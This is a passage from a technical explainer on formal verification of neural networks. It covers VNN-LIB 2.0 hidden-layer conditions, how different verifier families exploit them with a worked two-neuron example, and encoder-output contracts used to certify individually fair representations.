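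Assertions contain no quantifiers ("for every" or "there is"). Every query has one "there is an input" built in, and a "for every input" property becomes such a query when negated. A statement that needs both quantifiers in sequence cannot be written as a query. For example, a supplier might want to know whether an encoder E uses its whole contract set C, meaning that for every vector h in C there is an input x with E(x) = h.

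Conditions can use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Softmax needs exponentials and division, so a condition can't calculate attention weights from declared scores. If the softmax output is a tensor A in the model file, though, the author can declare A itself and write "this weight is at least 0.5" as a linear inequality on it. A condition still can't express the entropy of a row of weights, which measures how widely the attention is spread, because entropy needs logarithms. Someone would have to add that calculation to the model, which means editing its file.

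The language also doesn't allow partial indexing, so an assertion can't refer to a whole row or tensor. A box around a 30-dimensional latent vector takes 60 inequalities, and an upper limit on every attention weight in one head with ten tokens takes 100. A script can generate these inequalities, but they are hard to check by hand.

ONNX has numbered versions of its operator set, and a solver should currently stop with an error if the files in one query use different versions. An encoder from one company and a decoder from another may therefore need converting to the same version before a single query can cover both.

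### A condition on the function or on the file?

Roy and colleagues hold that a query should constrain the mathematical function a network represents, without referring to internal details of the model format, so declared names don't have to match those in the file. They also want to spare people from rewriting queries each time they refactor or re-export a model, which happens often. `declare-hidden` fits this principle badly because it contains the name of an internal tensor.

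The two-neuron network shows that the trouble goes beyond names. Double the first hidden value and halve it again afterwards:

    z1 = ReLU(2·x1 + 2·x2)
    z2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
    y  = z1/2 - z2

This network has the same output as the original for every input. If its ReLU tensor is also called "relu_out", the complete query above applies to it unchanged. At the input (1, -0.5), z1 is now 1, z2 is 1.5 and y is -1. All the assertions hold, so the query is satisfiable for this network, although it was unsatisfiable for the original.

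So a hidden-layer condition can distinguish between two networks that compute exactly the same function. A query without hidden declarations cannot, at least in exact arithmetic. Engineers also don't need to rescale anything to cause problems. In the small ONNX example from the first section, r was the result of a matrix multiplication before an addition. ONNX also has a single operator, Gemm, that does both steps, and a file that uses it has no tensor r to declare. (What a renamed tensor means for a proof about a deployed model is a matter for a later section.)

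The declaration is formally defensible because each node output is a function of the network's input, and the query constrains that function. But the file determines which function it is, so whoever writes the query has to know the file.

A query about an encoder's latent vector can often avoid internal names. If the encoder and decoder are separate files, the query can declare two networks and equate the encoder's output with the decoder's input, which makes the latent vector part of a public interface. Attention weights have no such interface. A property about them depends on one implementation, and the query's author has to recheck the declaration whenever someone exports the model again.

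### Other ways to refer to a hidden value

Solvers that translate the whole network into a formula, as Bollig does, have always had variables for hidden neurons. *MUC-G4* (2025), a paper on verifying compressed networks, uses two for each hidden neuron, one for its value before the activation function and one for its value after. The assumption z1 ≥ 1 is then another constraint in the formula. But the formula replaces the model and can't be run as a network, and someone has to trust that the translation is correct.

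Marabou, the successor to the Reluplex solver, works with variables of this kind, and its programming interface lets users bound them or add inequalities relating several of them. For linear conditions, this is about as expressive as `declare-hidden`. But the variables are specific to Marabou, so other tools can't use the resulting script.

DNNV, a framework that passes one property to many verifiers, refers to hidden values by slicing the network. If N is the two-neuron network with its three operations, N[:2] consists of the first two operations, so N[:2](x) is the vector (z1, z2). A property can include both N[:2](x) and N(x), which depend on the same x. The expression N[2:](h) is easy to confuse with N[:2](x), but it slices from the other end. With h as a free variable, it gives the cut network from the previous section and allows the same false counterexamples.

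Vehicle is a specification language at a higher level. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues presented it in a 2025 paper, and *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) gives its grammar. A network in Vehicle is a function with a type, and the language has no means of looking inside it. It does have "forall", and it lets one function take the result of another. An author can therefore split the two-neuron network into two files and write

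    @network front : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [2]
    @network back  : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

    @property safe = forall x .
      inBox x and 1 <= front x ! 0  =>  0 <= back (front x) ! 0

where the exclamation mark selects an entry and inBox stands for the four input bounds. This is much closer to how a person would state the property, since it is the property itself and not the query for its violation. It also follows the principle of Roy and colleagues to the letter, at the price of splitting the model. Vehicle's *Verifier Backends* page lists Marabou as the supported verifier, with others under consideration.

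| Notation | How the author refers to z1 | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| VNN-LIB 1.0 | Only by editing the model to make it an output | The edited file differs from the deployed one |
| VNN-LIB 2.0 | By the name of the ONNX tensor | A new export may rename or remove the tensor |
| Marabou | By the solver's own variable | Other solvers can't read the script |
| DNNV | By position in the chain of operations | An extra operation shifts the position |
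| Vehicle | As the output of a separate network | Someone has to split the model |

### Which solvers accept hidden declarations?

As of early December 2026, there is no public confirmation that any solver accepts `declare-hidden`. A solver can comply with VNN-LIB 2.0 without accepting it, because the standard defines subsets of the language and a `supports` command through which a solver reports what it can handle. Roy and colleagues designed it this way so that developers could adopt the new format without first adding support for multiple networks, hidden nodes or nonlinear arithmetic.

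The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* installs each registered solver, runs `supports` and stores the output, so users can search for solvers with particular features, such as support for convolutions. Its documentation names no solver that accepts hidden declarations. An entry listing such support would reflect only the solver's `supports` output, because the database doesn't test that output on a query.

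The 2026 competition was the first to use the new format, and it gives some indirect evidence of whether tools support hidden declarations. Ladner and colleagues reproduce descriptions of all thirteen tools, and none mentions these declarations. PyRAT's description comes closest, as its developers say they added support for multiple inputs, multiple networks and more complex properties. SobolBox accepts only version 1.0 and treats the network as a black box.

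The benchmarks gave anyone little reason to do more. All 24 in the regular track came in both versions of the format, so none of their properties needed a hidden variable, which version 1.0 can't express. Four benchmarks in the extended track, with 50 problems each, existed only in version 2.0, and their names suggest other new features: nonlinear constraints, isomorphic networks, monotonicity and multimodal input. When a tool didn't support a construct, it used the 1.0 file instead. A query with a hidden condition has no 1.0 file unless someone edits the model.

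The documentation for individual tools is no more encouraging. NNV describes a property-file reader that returns only lower and upper bounds on the input and constraints on the output. It doesn't return hidden-layer conditions, although the page refers to the 2024 competition and may be out of date. *VNN-LIB Python*, the official Python parser, can convert new queries into the format of earlier competitions. This makes it easier to connect an older solver, but the older format can't represent a hidden-layer condition.

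Solvers may still support `declare-hidden` fairly soon. Several leading teams have committed to the new standard, and the competition's organisers aim to stop using version 1.0 next year. Daggitt expected the upgrade to be relatively easy, offered help from a team of students, and supplied parsers that run between 2 and 1,000 times as fast as those in some existing solvers. But parsing the condition is easier than acting on it, and a solver must also use the condition in its search, or at least check it before reporting a counterexample.

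For now, anyone who wants to prove a property of a hidden tensor will probably have to make that tensor an output of the network. Version 2.0 makes this a little simpler because a network can have several outputs, so the edited file no longer has to join them into one vector. The person writing the property can declare Z with `declare-output` instead of `declare-hidden` and leave the assertions unchanged.

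## How does a verifier use a hidden-layer condition?

A verifier can ignore an assumption and still be sound. If it proves y ≥ 0 for every input in the box, the result also covers the inputs with z1 ≥ 1. But y ≥ 0 may not hold for the whole box. In the two-neuron example, y goes down to -2 at the input (1, -1), so a verifier that ignores the assumption z1 ≥ 1 can't prove "if z1 ≥ 1 then y ≥ 0".

The verifier has to use the condition in its search to prove the property, and how it does that depends on the type of solver. Below, s1 = x1 + x2 and s2 = x1 - x2 are the two sums before ReLU, so z1 = ReLU(s1), z2 = ReLU(s2) and y = z1 - z2.

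### Solvers with a variable for every neuron

SMT solvers represent the network as a logical formula, and mixed-integer solvers represent it as linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Both have a variable for every neuron, so a hidden-layer condition is one more constraint.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, give the usual mixed-integer encoding of a ReLU. Suppose the solver already knows that s lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it. The equation z = ReLU(s) then takes one extra variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

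    z ≥ 0
    z ≥ s
    z ≤ u·δ
    z ≤ s - l·(1 - δ)

With δ = 1, the last line becomes z ≤ s, which together with the second line gives z = s, so the neuron is on. With δ = 0, the third line forces z to 0, and the second then requires s ≤ 0, so the neuron is off. If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, the four lines describe the triangle relaxation from the first section.

In the example, l = -2 and u = 2 for both neurons. The row z1 ≥ 1 and the constraint z1 ≤ 2·δ1 together imply δ1 ≥ 1/2. Since δ1 is either 0 or 1, it must be 1, so the first neuron is on. The second neuron can be on or off, and the calculation in the second section rules out a violation in both cases, so the query is unsatisfiable.

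Marabou differs slightly in that it adds auxiliary variables, so that choosing a case only changes the bounds on a variable (Wu, Isac and colleagues, *Marabou 2.0*, 2024). For a ReLU the auxiliary variable is a = z - s, which is never negative. The "on" case sets a ≤ 0 and the "off" case sets z ≤ 0. The condition z1 ≥ 1 is also a bound, and it contradicts z1 ≤ 0, so Marabou can fix the first neuron as "on" before it starts searching. Marabou also recomputes bounds through the layers from the latest values whenever the search reaches a new state, so a condition on one neuron can narrow the ranges of others.

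Marabou can produce a certificate for an unsatisfiable result, but only some of its features support this. The certificate lists numbers by which to multiply the constraints so that they add up to a contradiction. For example, when both neurons are on, y is 2·x2, so a violation needs x2 < 0. Adding x1 + x2 ≥ 1 to -x1 ≥ -1 gives x2 ≥ 0, which contradicts x2 < 0. A checker can confirm this sum without repeating the search.

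Methods in this family are slow because the solver may have to try many combinations of cases, and the linear programs it solves along the way take a long time on large networks.

### Intersecting a set of hidden vectors

A second family computes the set of vectors that each layer can produce. A hidden-layer condition then removes part of that set, and the calculation continues with the rest.

This works well with star sets, which Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*, define in full. A star set consists of all vectors c + Vα, where c is a fixed vector, V is a matrix and α ranges over a polyhedron P. A weighted sum changes c and V but leaves P alone. To impose a condition h·z ≤ g on the vectors in the set, the verifier substitutes z = c + Vα and adds one inequality to P:

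    (h·V)·α ≤ g - h·c

The star set is empty exactly when P is empty, which a linear program can check. *NNV* (2020), which describes the verifier of that name, attributes much of the method's speed advantage over ordinary polyhedra to how easy these weighted sums and intersections are to compute.

In the two-neuron example α can be the input itself. The exact method splits the set at each ReLU and ends up with four stars:

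| z1 | z2 | Hidden vectors in the star | Adding z1 ≥ 1 | Adding y < 0 as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (α1 + α2, α1 - α2) | α1 + α2 ≥ 1 | 2·α2 < 0, so empty |
| on | off | (α1 + α2, 0) | α1 + α2 ≥ 1 | α1 + α2 < 0, so empty |
| off | on | (0, α1 - α2) | 0 ≥ 1, so empty | |
| off | off | (0, 0) | 0 ≥ 1, so empty | |

Every hidden vector remains linked to the input that produces it, so the condition also restricts the inputs. The cut network in the second section lacked this link, which is why it gave a false counterexample.

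The number of stars can double at every neuron. Antal and colleagues also describe an approximate method that keeps a single star and adds the triangle's three inequalities for each undecided neuron. It fails on the example because the relaxed star contains the false hidden vector (1, 2), now attached to the input (1, -1), whose true hidden vector is (0, 2). The lower bound on y is therefore -1.

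Zonotopes are a kind of set that takes less computation to work with. A zonotope is the image of a cube under a linear map, so a list of factors, each between -1 and 1, determines each vector in it. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, point out that a zonotope keeps its factors as it passes through the network and only gains new ones for the approximation error at each nonlinear layer. The input, hidden and output sets therefore share factors, and the verifier can rewrite a constraint on a later set as a constraint on the inputs. Koller and colleagues mainly use this to carry the forbidden outputs back to the input set, but they note that it also works for a case split on a hidden set.

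The rewritten constraint has to allow for the worst approximation error. For the first neuron, the enclosure is z1 = s1/2 + 1/2 + e/2, where e is an error factor between -1 and 1. The condition z1 ≥ 1 becomes s1 ≥ 1 - e, and since e might be 1, this guarantees only that s1 ≥ 0. The verifier can then repeat the step using this bound. When s1 ≥ 0, the neuron is on, so the error disappears and the condition becomes s1 ≥ 1. Koller and colleagues build this kind of repetition into their verifier.

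### Bound propagation and the multiplier

The fastest verifiers on large networks use bound propagation, which makes a condition harder to include. The method works backwards from the output, replacing each undecided ReLU with a straight line below or above it, until it has a linear function of the inputs that lies below y. This function is easy to minimize over a box, because each input is at one end of its range at the minimum.

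Without the condition, this method finds the exact minimum in the example. The verifier uses z1 ≥ 0 and the upper edge of the triangle, z2 ≤ (s2 + 2)/2, to get y ≥ -(x1 - x2 + 2)/2. The minimum of this bound is -2, at (1, -1), which is also the true minimum of y. But no step of the method uses a list of constraints to which someone could add z1 ≥ 1.

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solved this problem for case splits. A complete verifier's case splitting is usually called branch and bound, and it gives each part of the problem an extra constraint, s ≥ 0 or s < 0. Earlier bound propagation could use this constraint to simplify the split neuron, but not to restrict the values of other neurons. The paper illustrates this with the same two sums as the example here, using x + y as the input to one ReLU and x - y ≥ 0 as the split on another.

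The verifier accounts for the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a number β ≥ 0 that sets the penalty for violating it. For a split s ≥ 0, the verifier minimises y - β·s instead of y. On inputs that satisfy the split, β·s ≥ 0, so y - β·s is at most y. A lower bound on y - β·s over the whole box is therefore also a lower bound on y for those inputs. For s < 0, the verifier adds β·s instead.

Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, and β = 0 gives the bound of the older method, CROWN. The verifier searches for a good β by gradient ascent and can stop at any time without risking a false proof. Wang and colleagues tested this on three small image networks with 100 properties each. A verifier based on linear programming took between 2,368 and 2,871 seconds on average, while theirs took between 6 and 118 seconds.

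### The two-neuron example with a multiplier

The same idea works for a condition with a threshold. If z1 ≥ 1, the first neuron is on, so z1 equals s1 and the condition becomes s1 ≥ 1. The verifier adds β·(1 - s1), which is never positive when the condition holds.

It also needs a relaxation of the second neuron. On the whole box s2 ranges from -2 to 2, but the condition leaves only the triangle of inputs with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where s2 stays between -1 and 1. The upper edge of the relaxation is then (s2 + 1)/2, and

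    y ≥ (x1 + x2) - (x1 - x2 + 1)/2 = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 - 0.5

With the multiplier, the quantity to minimise over the plain input box is

    (0.5 - β)·x1 + (1.5 - β)·x2 + β - 0.5

| β | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|
| 0 | -2.5 |
| 0.5 | -1 |
| 1 | -0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | -0.5 |

At β = 1.5 the x2 term vanishes, leaving 1 - x1, which is never negative on the box, and this proves the property. With β = 0 the bound is worse than the -2 obtained by ignoring the condition, because the calculation replaces z1 with s1. That replacement is correct only when the first neuron is on, and elsewhere in the box s1 drops to -2.

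The proof needs both the multiplier and the narrower range for s2. With the old range of [-2, 2], the upper edge is (s2 + 2)/2 and every bound in the table is 0.5 lower, so the best bound is -0.5 and the proof fails. The verifier can also use a multiplier to find the narrower range. To bound s2 from above, it adds 1·(s1 - 1), which isn't negative when the condition holds, and gets x1 - x2 + x1 + x2 - 1 = 2·x1 - 1, which is at most 1.

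The more places the verifier uses the condition in, the better the bound:

| How the verifier uses z1 ≥ 1 | Best lower bound on y |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | -2 |
| Adds it to the relaxation and keeps both triangles | -1 |
| Also treats the first neuron as on | -0.5 |
| Also narrows the range of s2 to [-1, 1] | 0 |

The true minimum under the condition is 0, so the last bound is exact.

### Conditions on several neurons

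Beta-CROWN's multipliers deal with the sign of one neuron at a time. A condition such as z1 ≥ z2 involves two neurons, and a condition on a latent representation may involve hundreds. GCP-CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues' 2022 paper, accepts any linear inequality over the neurons of any layers:

    h·s + g·z + q·δ ≤ d

Here s and z collect the values before and after ReLU throughout the network, δ collects the on/off variables, and h, g, q and d are fixed numbers. In simplified form, the bound is

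    lowest y under the constraint
      ≥ lowest value of  y + β·(h·s + g·z + q·δ - d)
        over the input box and the relaxed network, for any β ≥ 0

The verifier writes the condition as a ≤ constraint, so z1 ≥ 1 becomes -z1 ≤ -1, and z1 ≥ z2 becomes -z1 + z2 ≤ 0. As it works back through the layers, it adds β times the constraint's coefficients to its own coefficients for the neurons involved. This method needs no linear programming solver and can still run on a graphics processor. Beta-CROWN is the special case in which each constraint fixes the sign of one s.

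Zhang and colleagues developed this for cutting planes, or cuts. A cut is an inequality that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. The second section used one without the name: z1 + z2 ≤ 2 holds for every input in the box and excludes the false vector (1, 2). With a multiplier of 1 on this cut and 2 on the condition, the example takes one line:

    y + 1·(z1 + z2 - 2) + 2·(1 - z1) = 0

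When the condition holds, neither added term is positive, so y ≥ 0. The verifier doesn't have to narrow any range, but someone has to find the cut first.

In GCP-CROWN, a commercial mixed-integer solver finds the cuts on CPUs, with its case splitting switched off, while bound propagation runs in parallel on a GPU. In 2022, GCP-CROWN became the first verifier to solve all 300 problems in the oval20 benchmark, with an average time under five seconds on each of the three networks. Of the 30 problems in oval21, an attack had already found counterexamples to three. GCP-CROWN verified 22 or 23 of the rest (the paper's text and results table differ), compared with 11 for the winner of the 2021 competition. The method became part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2022 competition.

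### Why an assumption is not a cut

Zhang and colleagues state that their procedure works for arbitrary constraints, but they test only cuts. This doesn't affect the validity of the bound, since the argument about multipliers doesn't depend on where an inequality came from. Cuts and other constraints are quite different in other ways.

A cut removes no real behaviour, but an assumption such as z1 ≥ 1 does. The input (1, -1) is in the box, and the network maps it to the hidden vector (0, 2), which the assumption excludes. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) makes the difference precise by defining a set of constraints as a lemma derived from a query if every input that satisfies the query also satisfies the constraints. For the query "an input in the box with y < 0", z1 + z2 ≤ 2 is a lemma, while z1 ≥ 1 is not, because (1, -1) satisfies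 the query and has z1 = 0. Adding a lemma leaves the answer unchanged, whereas adding an assumption can turn a satisfiable query into an unsatisfiable one. The paper's own lemmas relate several neurons at once, and the verifier picks a few neurons to derive them for. With these lemmas, Marabou solved 49% more robustness queries on digit networks and took 17% less time.

An assumption can cause two kinds of mistake that a valid cut can't. The first is to use a bound that depends on the assumption after the assumption has been dropped. Under z1 ≥ 1, the range of s2 is [-1, 1]. If a verifier reused that range for the same box without the condition, it would conclude that z2 is at most 1 and therefore that y ≥ -1, although y reaches -2. So the verifier has to record which of its bounds rely on the assumption.

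The second mistake is to assume something impossible. Suppose someone types z1 ≥ 3 instead of z1 ≥ 1. Since s1 never exceeds 2, the added term β·(3 - s1) is at least β everywhere in the box, and the bound on y rises without limit as β grows. The verifier then correctly reports that no input both meets the condition and violates the property, but this would be true of any property. Wang and colleagues use the same effect to discard impossible combinations of splits. A user's assumption is worth checking with a separate query that contains only the assumption and the input box. If that query is unsatisfiable, the proof covers no inputs.

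### Tightening the rest of the network

In the example, recomputing the range of another neuron completed the proof. Large networks have far more hidden neurons than outputs, and recomputing all the hidden neurons' ranges in every branch takes a lot of computation. Verifiers therefore usually compute the ranges once, at the start, and then work only on the final bound. A verifier that does this would add a condition only to the last calculation and lose most of the condition's effect.

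The closest test of a user's assumption in bound propagation is INVPROP, a method from *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023). It computes a region containing the preimage of a set of outputs, for example all states from which a controller would steer a vehicle into an obstacle. The output condition excludes most of the network's real behaviour, so it is an assumption rather than a cut. INVPROP enforces this condition with a multiplier and uses it to narrow the ranges of all earlier neurons.

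The verifier has to pass through the network repeatedly, because narrower ranges in one layer improve the relaxations in others, which then allow still narrower ranges. In one control problem, repeating the passes narrowed the ranges in a hidden layer by two orders of magnitude and shrank the computed region by four orders of magnitude. On the simplest control benchmark, INVPROP computed a region more than 2,500 times tighter than an earlier method's, and did so 2.5 times as fast. INVPROP, which is also part of α,β-CROWN, puts its condition on the output, so the experiments don't cover an assumption about a hidden layer with a conclusion about a later one.

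*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) narrows hidden ranges with less computation. It first turns constraints into linear inequalities on the inputs. Suppose a branch requires a neuron's pre-activation value s to be at least t. The verifier already has a linear function of the inputs that is an upper bound on s, so that function must also be at least t. In the first layer, this inequality is equivalent to the original constraint because s is itself linear in the inputs. In deeper layers it is weaker because the upper bound depends on the relaxations in between.

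The verifier can then use the inequality in two ways. One is relaxed clipping, which shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains all the inputs satisfying the inequality. In the example, x1 + x2 ≥ 1 shrinks the box from [-1, 1] to [0, 1] for both x1 and x2. Recomputing s2 on the smaller box gives the range [-1, 1], exactly as needed. But the final bound over this box is only -0.5, because the box includes (0, 0), which doesn't meet the condition.

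Complete clipping keeps the inequality and finds the best multiplier for each bound. With one inequality, it needs no gradient steps. As the multiplier β grows, the slope of the bound changes only where the coefficient of some input becomes zero, so the verifier sorts those values of β and finds the best one. In the example, the values are 0.5 and 1.5, and 1.5 gives the bound of 0. With several inequalities, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear programming solver limited to ten iterations, at similar accuracy.

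They added both methods to α,β-CROWN and counted the subproblems it had to examine:

| Benchmark | Subproblems before | With complete clipping | Total time before | With complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (neural controllers) | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 84 s |
| acasxu (collision avoidance) | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys (computer systems) | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 2,846 s |

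The 96% reduction on lsnc saved only about a quarter of the time, and on nn4sys the verifier halved the subproblems but took almost twice as long. Relaxed clipping reduced the count less but cut the nn4sys time to about 1,200 seconds. The gain in solved problems was clearest on hard tasks. For the largest of three control problems, the verifier without clipping and the one with relaxed clipping both ran out of time after three days, while complete clipping finished in 29 hours. On two image benchmarks with larger ReLU networks, clipping raised the number of verified properties from 121 to 131 and from 138 to 144. (Zhou and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, which belongs to the section on attention.)

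### Reusing what an earlier query ruled out

People who use hidden-layer conditions are likely to run many similar queries, for instance with thresholds of 1, 1.2 and 1.5. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) describe how a verifier can reuse work from one query in the next. When the verifier finds that a combination of on/off states is impossible, it stores the combination as a conflict. A later query can skip every branch that contains that combination.

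This is sound if the later query refines the earlier one. Elsaleh and colleagues define this to mean that the later query's input set and its set of forbidden outputs each lie inside the earlier query's. Any input that satisfied the later query would then also satisfy the earlier one, so anything ruled out for the earlier query is also ruled out for the later one.

The method was tested in the verifier Marabou. One task was to find the largest change to a digit image that provably does not change its label, which takes a series of queries with different limits on the size of the change. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.35 times, and Marabou finished 185 of 1,000 images instead of 160. For queries about a spacecraft controller, in which the verifier repeatedly split the input region, the speedup was 1.92 times. In a third task, finding a small set of pixels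 that determines a label, the final sets were only slightly smaller (844 pixels on average instead of 849).

The argument behind the definition also applies to hidden layers, though the definition doesn't mention them. Raising the threshold on z1 from 1 to 1.5 only removes inputs, so all conflicts remain valid. Lowering it to 0.5 adds inputs, which can invalidate a conflict. When y < 0, the two neurons can't both be on if z1 ≥ 1, but they can if the condition is loosened to z1 ≥ 0.5. For example, both are on at the input (1, -0.5), where z1 is 0.5, z2 is 1.5 and y is -1. A verifier that kept the old conflict would miss this counterexample.

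### How much would a user's condition help?

Each family of solvers has a sound way to use a linear hidden-layer condition, but how well they perform with one is an open question. None of the experiments above measures this directly, because their constraints came from the solver's own case splits, from cuts, or from conditions on inputs and outputs. Roy and colleagues don't measure it either.

The published speedups may not carry over to conditions that users choose. A solver splits on a neuron because its relaxation is poor, and each split removes that source of error, whereas a user picks a condition for its meaning. The condition z1 ≥ 1 settles one neuron and halves the range of the other, but z1 ≤ 1.5 would settle neither. A condition on a weighted sum of 128 latent values might settle none of those neurons. The verifier would then do extra work in each branch to tighten the bounds slightly,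 and the nn4sys result shows that this can make verification slower.

The input region may matter even more. Most image benchmarks let each pixel vary only slightly, so the hidden ranges start out fairly narrow. But a condition such as "the features represent a road that bends right" is useful because nobody has to describe the images, so the natural input set is every possible image. Kotha and colleagues note that bounds computed from such a large domain are almost uninformative before the verifier applies the output condition. Their results suggest that a strong assumption can make up for this on small control problems. There are no comparable figures for an assumption on a deep layer of a large encoder, either for proof time or for how much the relaxations between that layer and the input weaken the condition.

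## How can an encoder's output serve as a contract between two models?

One way to avoid weak bounds in a large joined network is to verify the encoder and the model behind it separately, with a contract C between them. It takes two proofs:

    encoder proof:  for every x in X,  E(x) is in C
    decoder proof:  for every h in C,  D(h) is not in U

Together the two proofs cover the joined model, because E(x) is always one of the vectors that the decoder proof covers. The argument doesn't depend on how anyone found the proofs, so two companies can use different solvers without showing each other their weights. If one of them retrains the encoder, it only has to repeat the encoder proof.

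As with any cut, the price is precision, since the decoder also has to behave well on vectors in C that no input produces.

### A fair classifier that fails the proof

The two-neuron example can serve as an encoder, with the latent vector h = (z1, z2). Suppose x1 is a loan applicant's scaled income and x2 is an attribute that shouldn't affect the decision. One applicant has x = (0.5, 0), and applicants count as similar if they have the same x1 and any x2 from -0.3 to 0.3. Both neurons are on for all of them, so their latent vectors are (0.5 + x2, 0.5 - x2), which form a line segment from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.2). In the smallest box around this segment, each latent value ranges from 0.2 to 0.8.

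Suppose a lender approves applicants when h1 + h2 is at least 0.9. For everyone on the segment, x2 cancels out and the sum is 1, so the lender approves them all. But the box also contains (0.2, 0.2), where the sum is 0.4, so the decoder proof fails even though x2 doesn't affect the decision for any applicant on the segment.

Adding the condition h1 + h2 = 1 to the contract would repair the proof. But the encoder's owner would have to know that this sum matters, and another lender's classifier might need a different condition. A box is cruder, but it is easy to state and works for any classifier that tolerates small shifts.

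### Similar people, nearby vectors

Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020) used this scheme in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* to train and certify models for individual fairness, which here means that similar people get the same decision. A data regulator defines which people count as similar, a data producer trains the encoder, and a data consumer trains a classifier on the latent vectors. In one of the paper's examples, two people are similar if each numerical attribute, such as income, differs by at most a set amount and every categorical attribute other than race is the same.

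The producer trains the encoder to satisfy

    if x and x' are similar, then |E(x)_j - E(x')_j| ≤ δ for every latent coordinate j

where producer and consumer agree on δ beforehand. The largest difference in any coordinate is known as the l-infinity distance, and the vectors within a given l-infinity distance of a point form a box around it.

During training, gradient descent searches for a person x' who is similar to x but whose latent vector is too far from E(x). The optimiser then adjusts the encoder to reduce the excess distance, and the search starts again. Attributes such as race don't vary smoothly, so the search uses mixtures of categories whose shares add up to 1. The training loss also includes prediction accuracy, because otherwise the encoder could satisfy the condition by mapping everyone to the same point. The consumer trains the classifier to give the same prediction when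 each latent coordinate shifts by up to δ.

Training guarantees nothing for a particular person, so the proofs are done afterwards, one person at a time. The producer computes z = E(x) and the largest distance ε between z and the latent vector of any similar person. To find ε, it solves one mixed-integer program per latent coordinate, in which each categorical feature takes a single category instead of a mixture. The consumer receives z and ε and proves that the classifier gives the same label everywhere in the box of radius ε around z. It doesn't need the person's data or the definition of similarity.

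In the main experiments the classifier is a logistic regression, which makes the consumer's proof very short. If the score is w·h + b and a positive score means approval, the lowest score in the box is

    w·z + b - ε·(|w1| + ... + |wk|)

For the lender above this is 1 - 0.9 - 0.3 × 2 = -0.5, so the proof fails, as before.

Using one ε for every coordinate also reduces precision. If one latent value can move by 0.3 and the other 19 by only 0.01, the box still allows 0.3 for all 20. The producer already computes a separate bound for each coordinate, so passing on all 20 numbers would give a smaller box without extra solving.

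### How many people get a certificate?

Ruoss and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, with encoders that had at most one hidden layer of 20 neurons and 20 latent values. The table shows their results when similar records can differ in some categories and by up to 0.3 standard deviations in numerical attributes. In the Adult dataset of US census records, this means two similar people can differ in gender and by up to about four years in age. The ordinary encoder was trained for accuracy alone.

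| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, fair | Certified, ordinary | Certified, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 83.3% | 81.3% | 47.5% | 97.6% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 65.6% | 63.7% | 30.9% | 75.6% |
| Crime (violent crime by community) | 84.4% | 81.5% | 6.2% | 63.3% |
| German (credit risk) | 76.0% | 70.0% | 68.0% | 95.5% |
| Health (ten-year mortality) | 80.7% | 80.7% | 24.7% | 97.3% |
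| Law School (passing the bar exam) | 84.4% | 84.5% | 11.6% | 28.9% |

The certified rate is the share of people in the test set for whom both proofs succeeded. It is a lower bound on the share the model treats fairly, because the box can make a proof fail even when the decision is fair. When only categories could change, the rate reached 100% on four datasets. The proofs took between 0.02 and 1.23 seconds per person on average.

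A high certified rate can also come from a classifier that no longer distinguishes between people. In the German data, 71% of the test set are good credit risks, so calling everyone a good risk would be 71% accurate, slightly more than the fair model. The fair model's balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on good and bad risks, was 49.8%, about the same as the 50% that a constant answer gets. Its 95.5% certified rate is therefore weak evidence of fair treatment. The Health result is much more convincing, because balanced accuracy fell only from 77.2% to 76.5%.

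The same pattern appears when the consumer has a task that the producer didn't train for. Ruoss and colleagues trained an encoder for the Health data to also preserve enough information to reconstruct the original attributes, then trained classifiers for five diagnosis labels that weren't used to train the encoder. The certified rates ranged from 86.1% to 98.4%, but the higher a label's certified rate, the lower its balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy was 70.8% for the label with the lowest certified rate and 56.0% for the label with the highest.

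How the consumer trains matters more for complex classifiers. With logistic regression, training for robustness raised the certified rate by at most about 7 percentage points. With two hidden layers of 20 neurons, it raised the rate from 34% to 70.8% on the Health data and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

On a larger encoder, with 200 hidden neurons and 200 latent values, the exact solver took 31.9 seconds per person and certified 92.6%. A linear relaxation took 1.13 seconds and certified 91.4%, so giving up exactness lowered the certified share by only 1.2 percentage points in this test.

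The consumer has to trust the producer's ε, because checking it would require the encoder, the person's data and the similarity definition, none of which the producer has to share under the contract. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme fails if the producer deliberately learns a discriminatory representation or ignores the agreed definition of similarity.

### Smoothing instead of exact bounds

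Mixed-integer programs are too slow for large image models. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) keeps the contract but replaces both proofs with statistical ones. It defines similar faces using Glow, a generative model that converts an image into a vector of the same size and back without loss. Moving the vector in a fixed direction can, for instance, make the skin paler or the face younger. Images count as similar to a given one if their vectors lie on a short line segment through its vector. An encoder R then maps Glow's vectors to a representation of 512 numbers, which the consumer's classifier takes as input.

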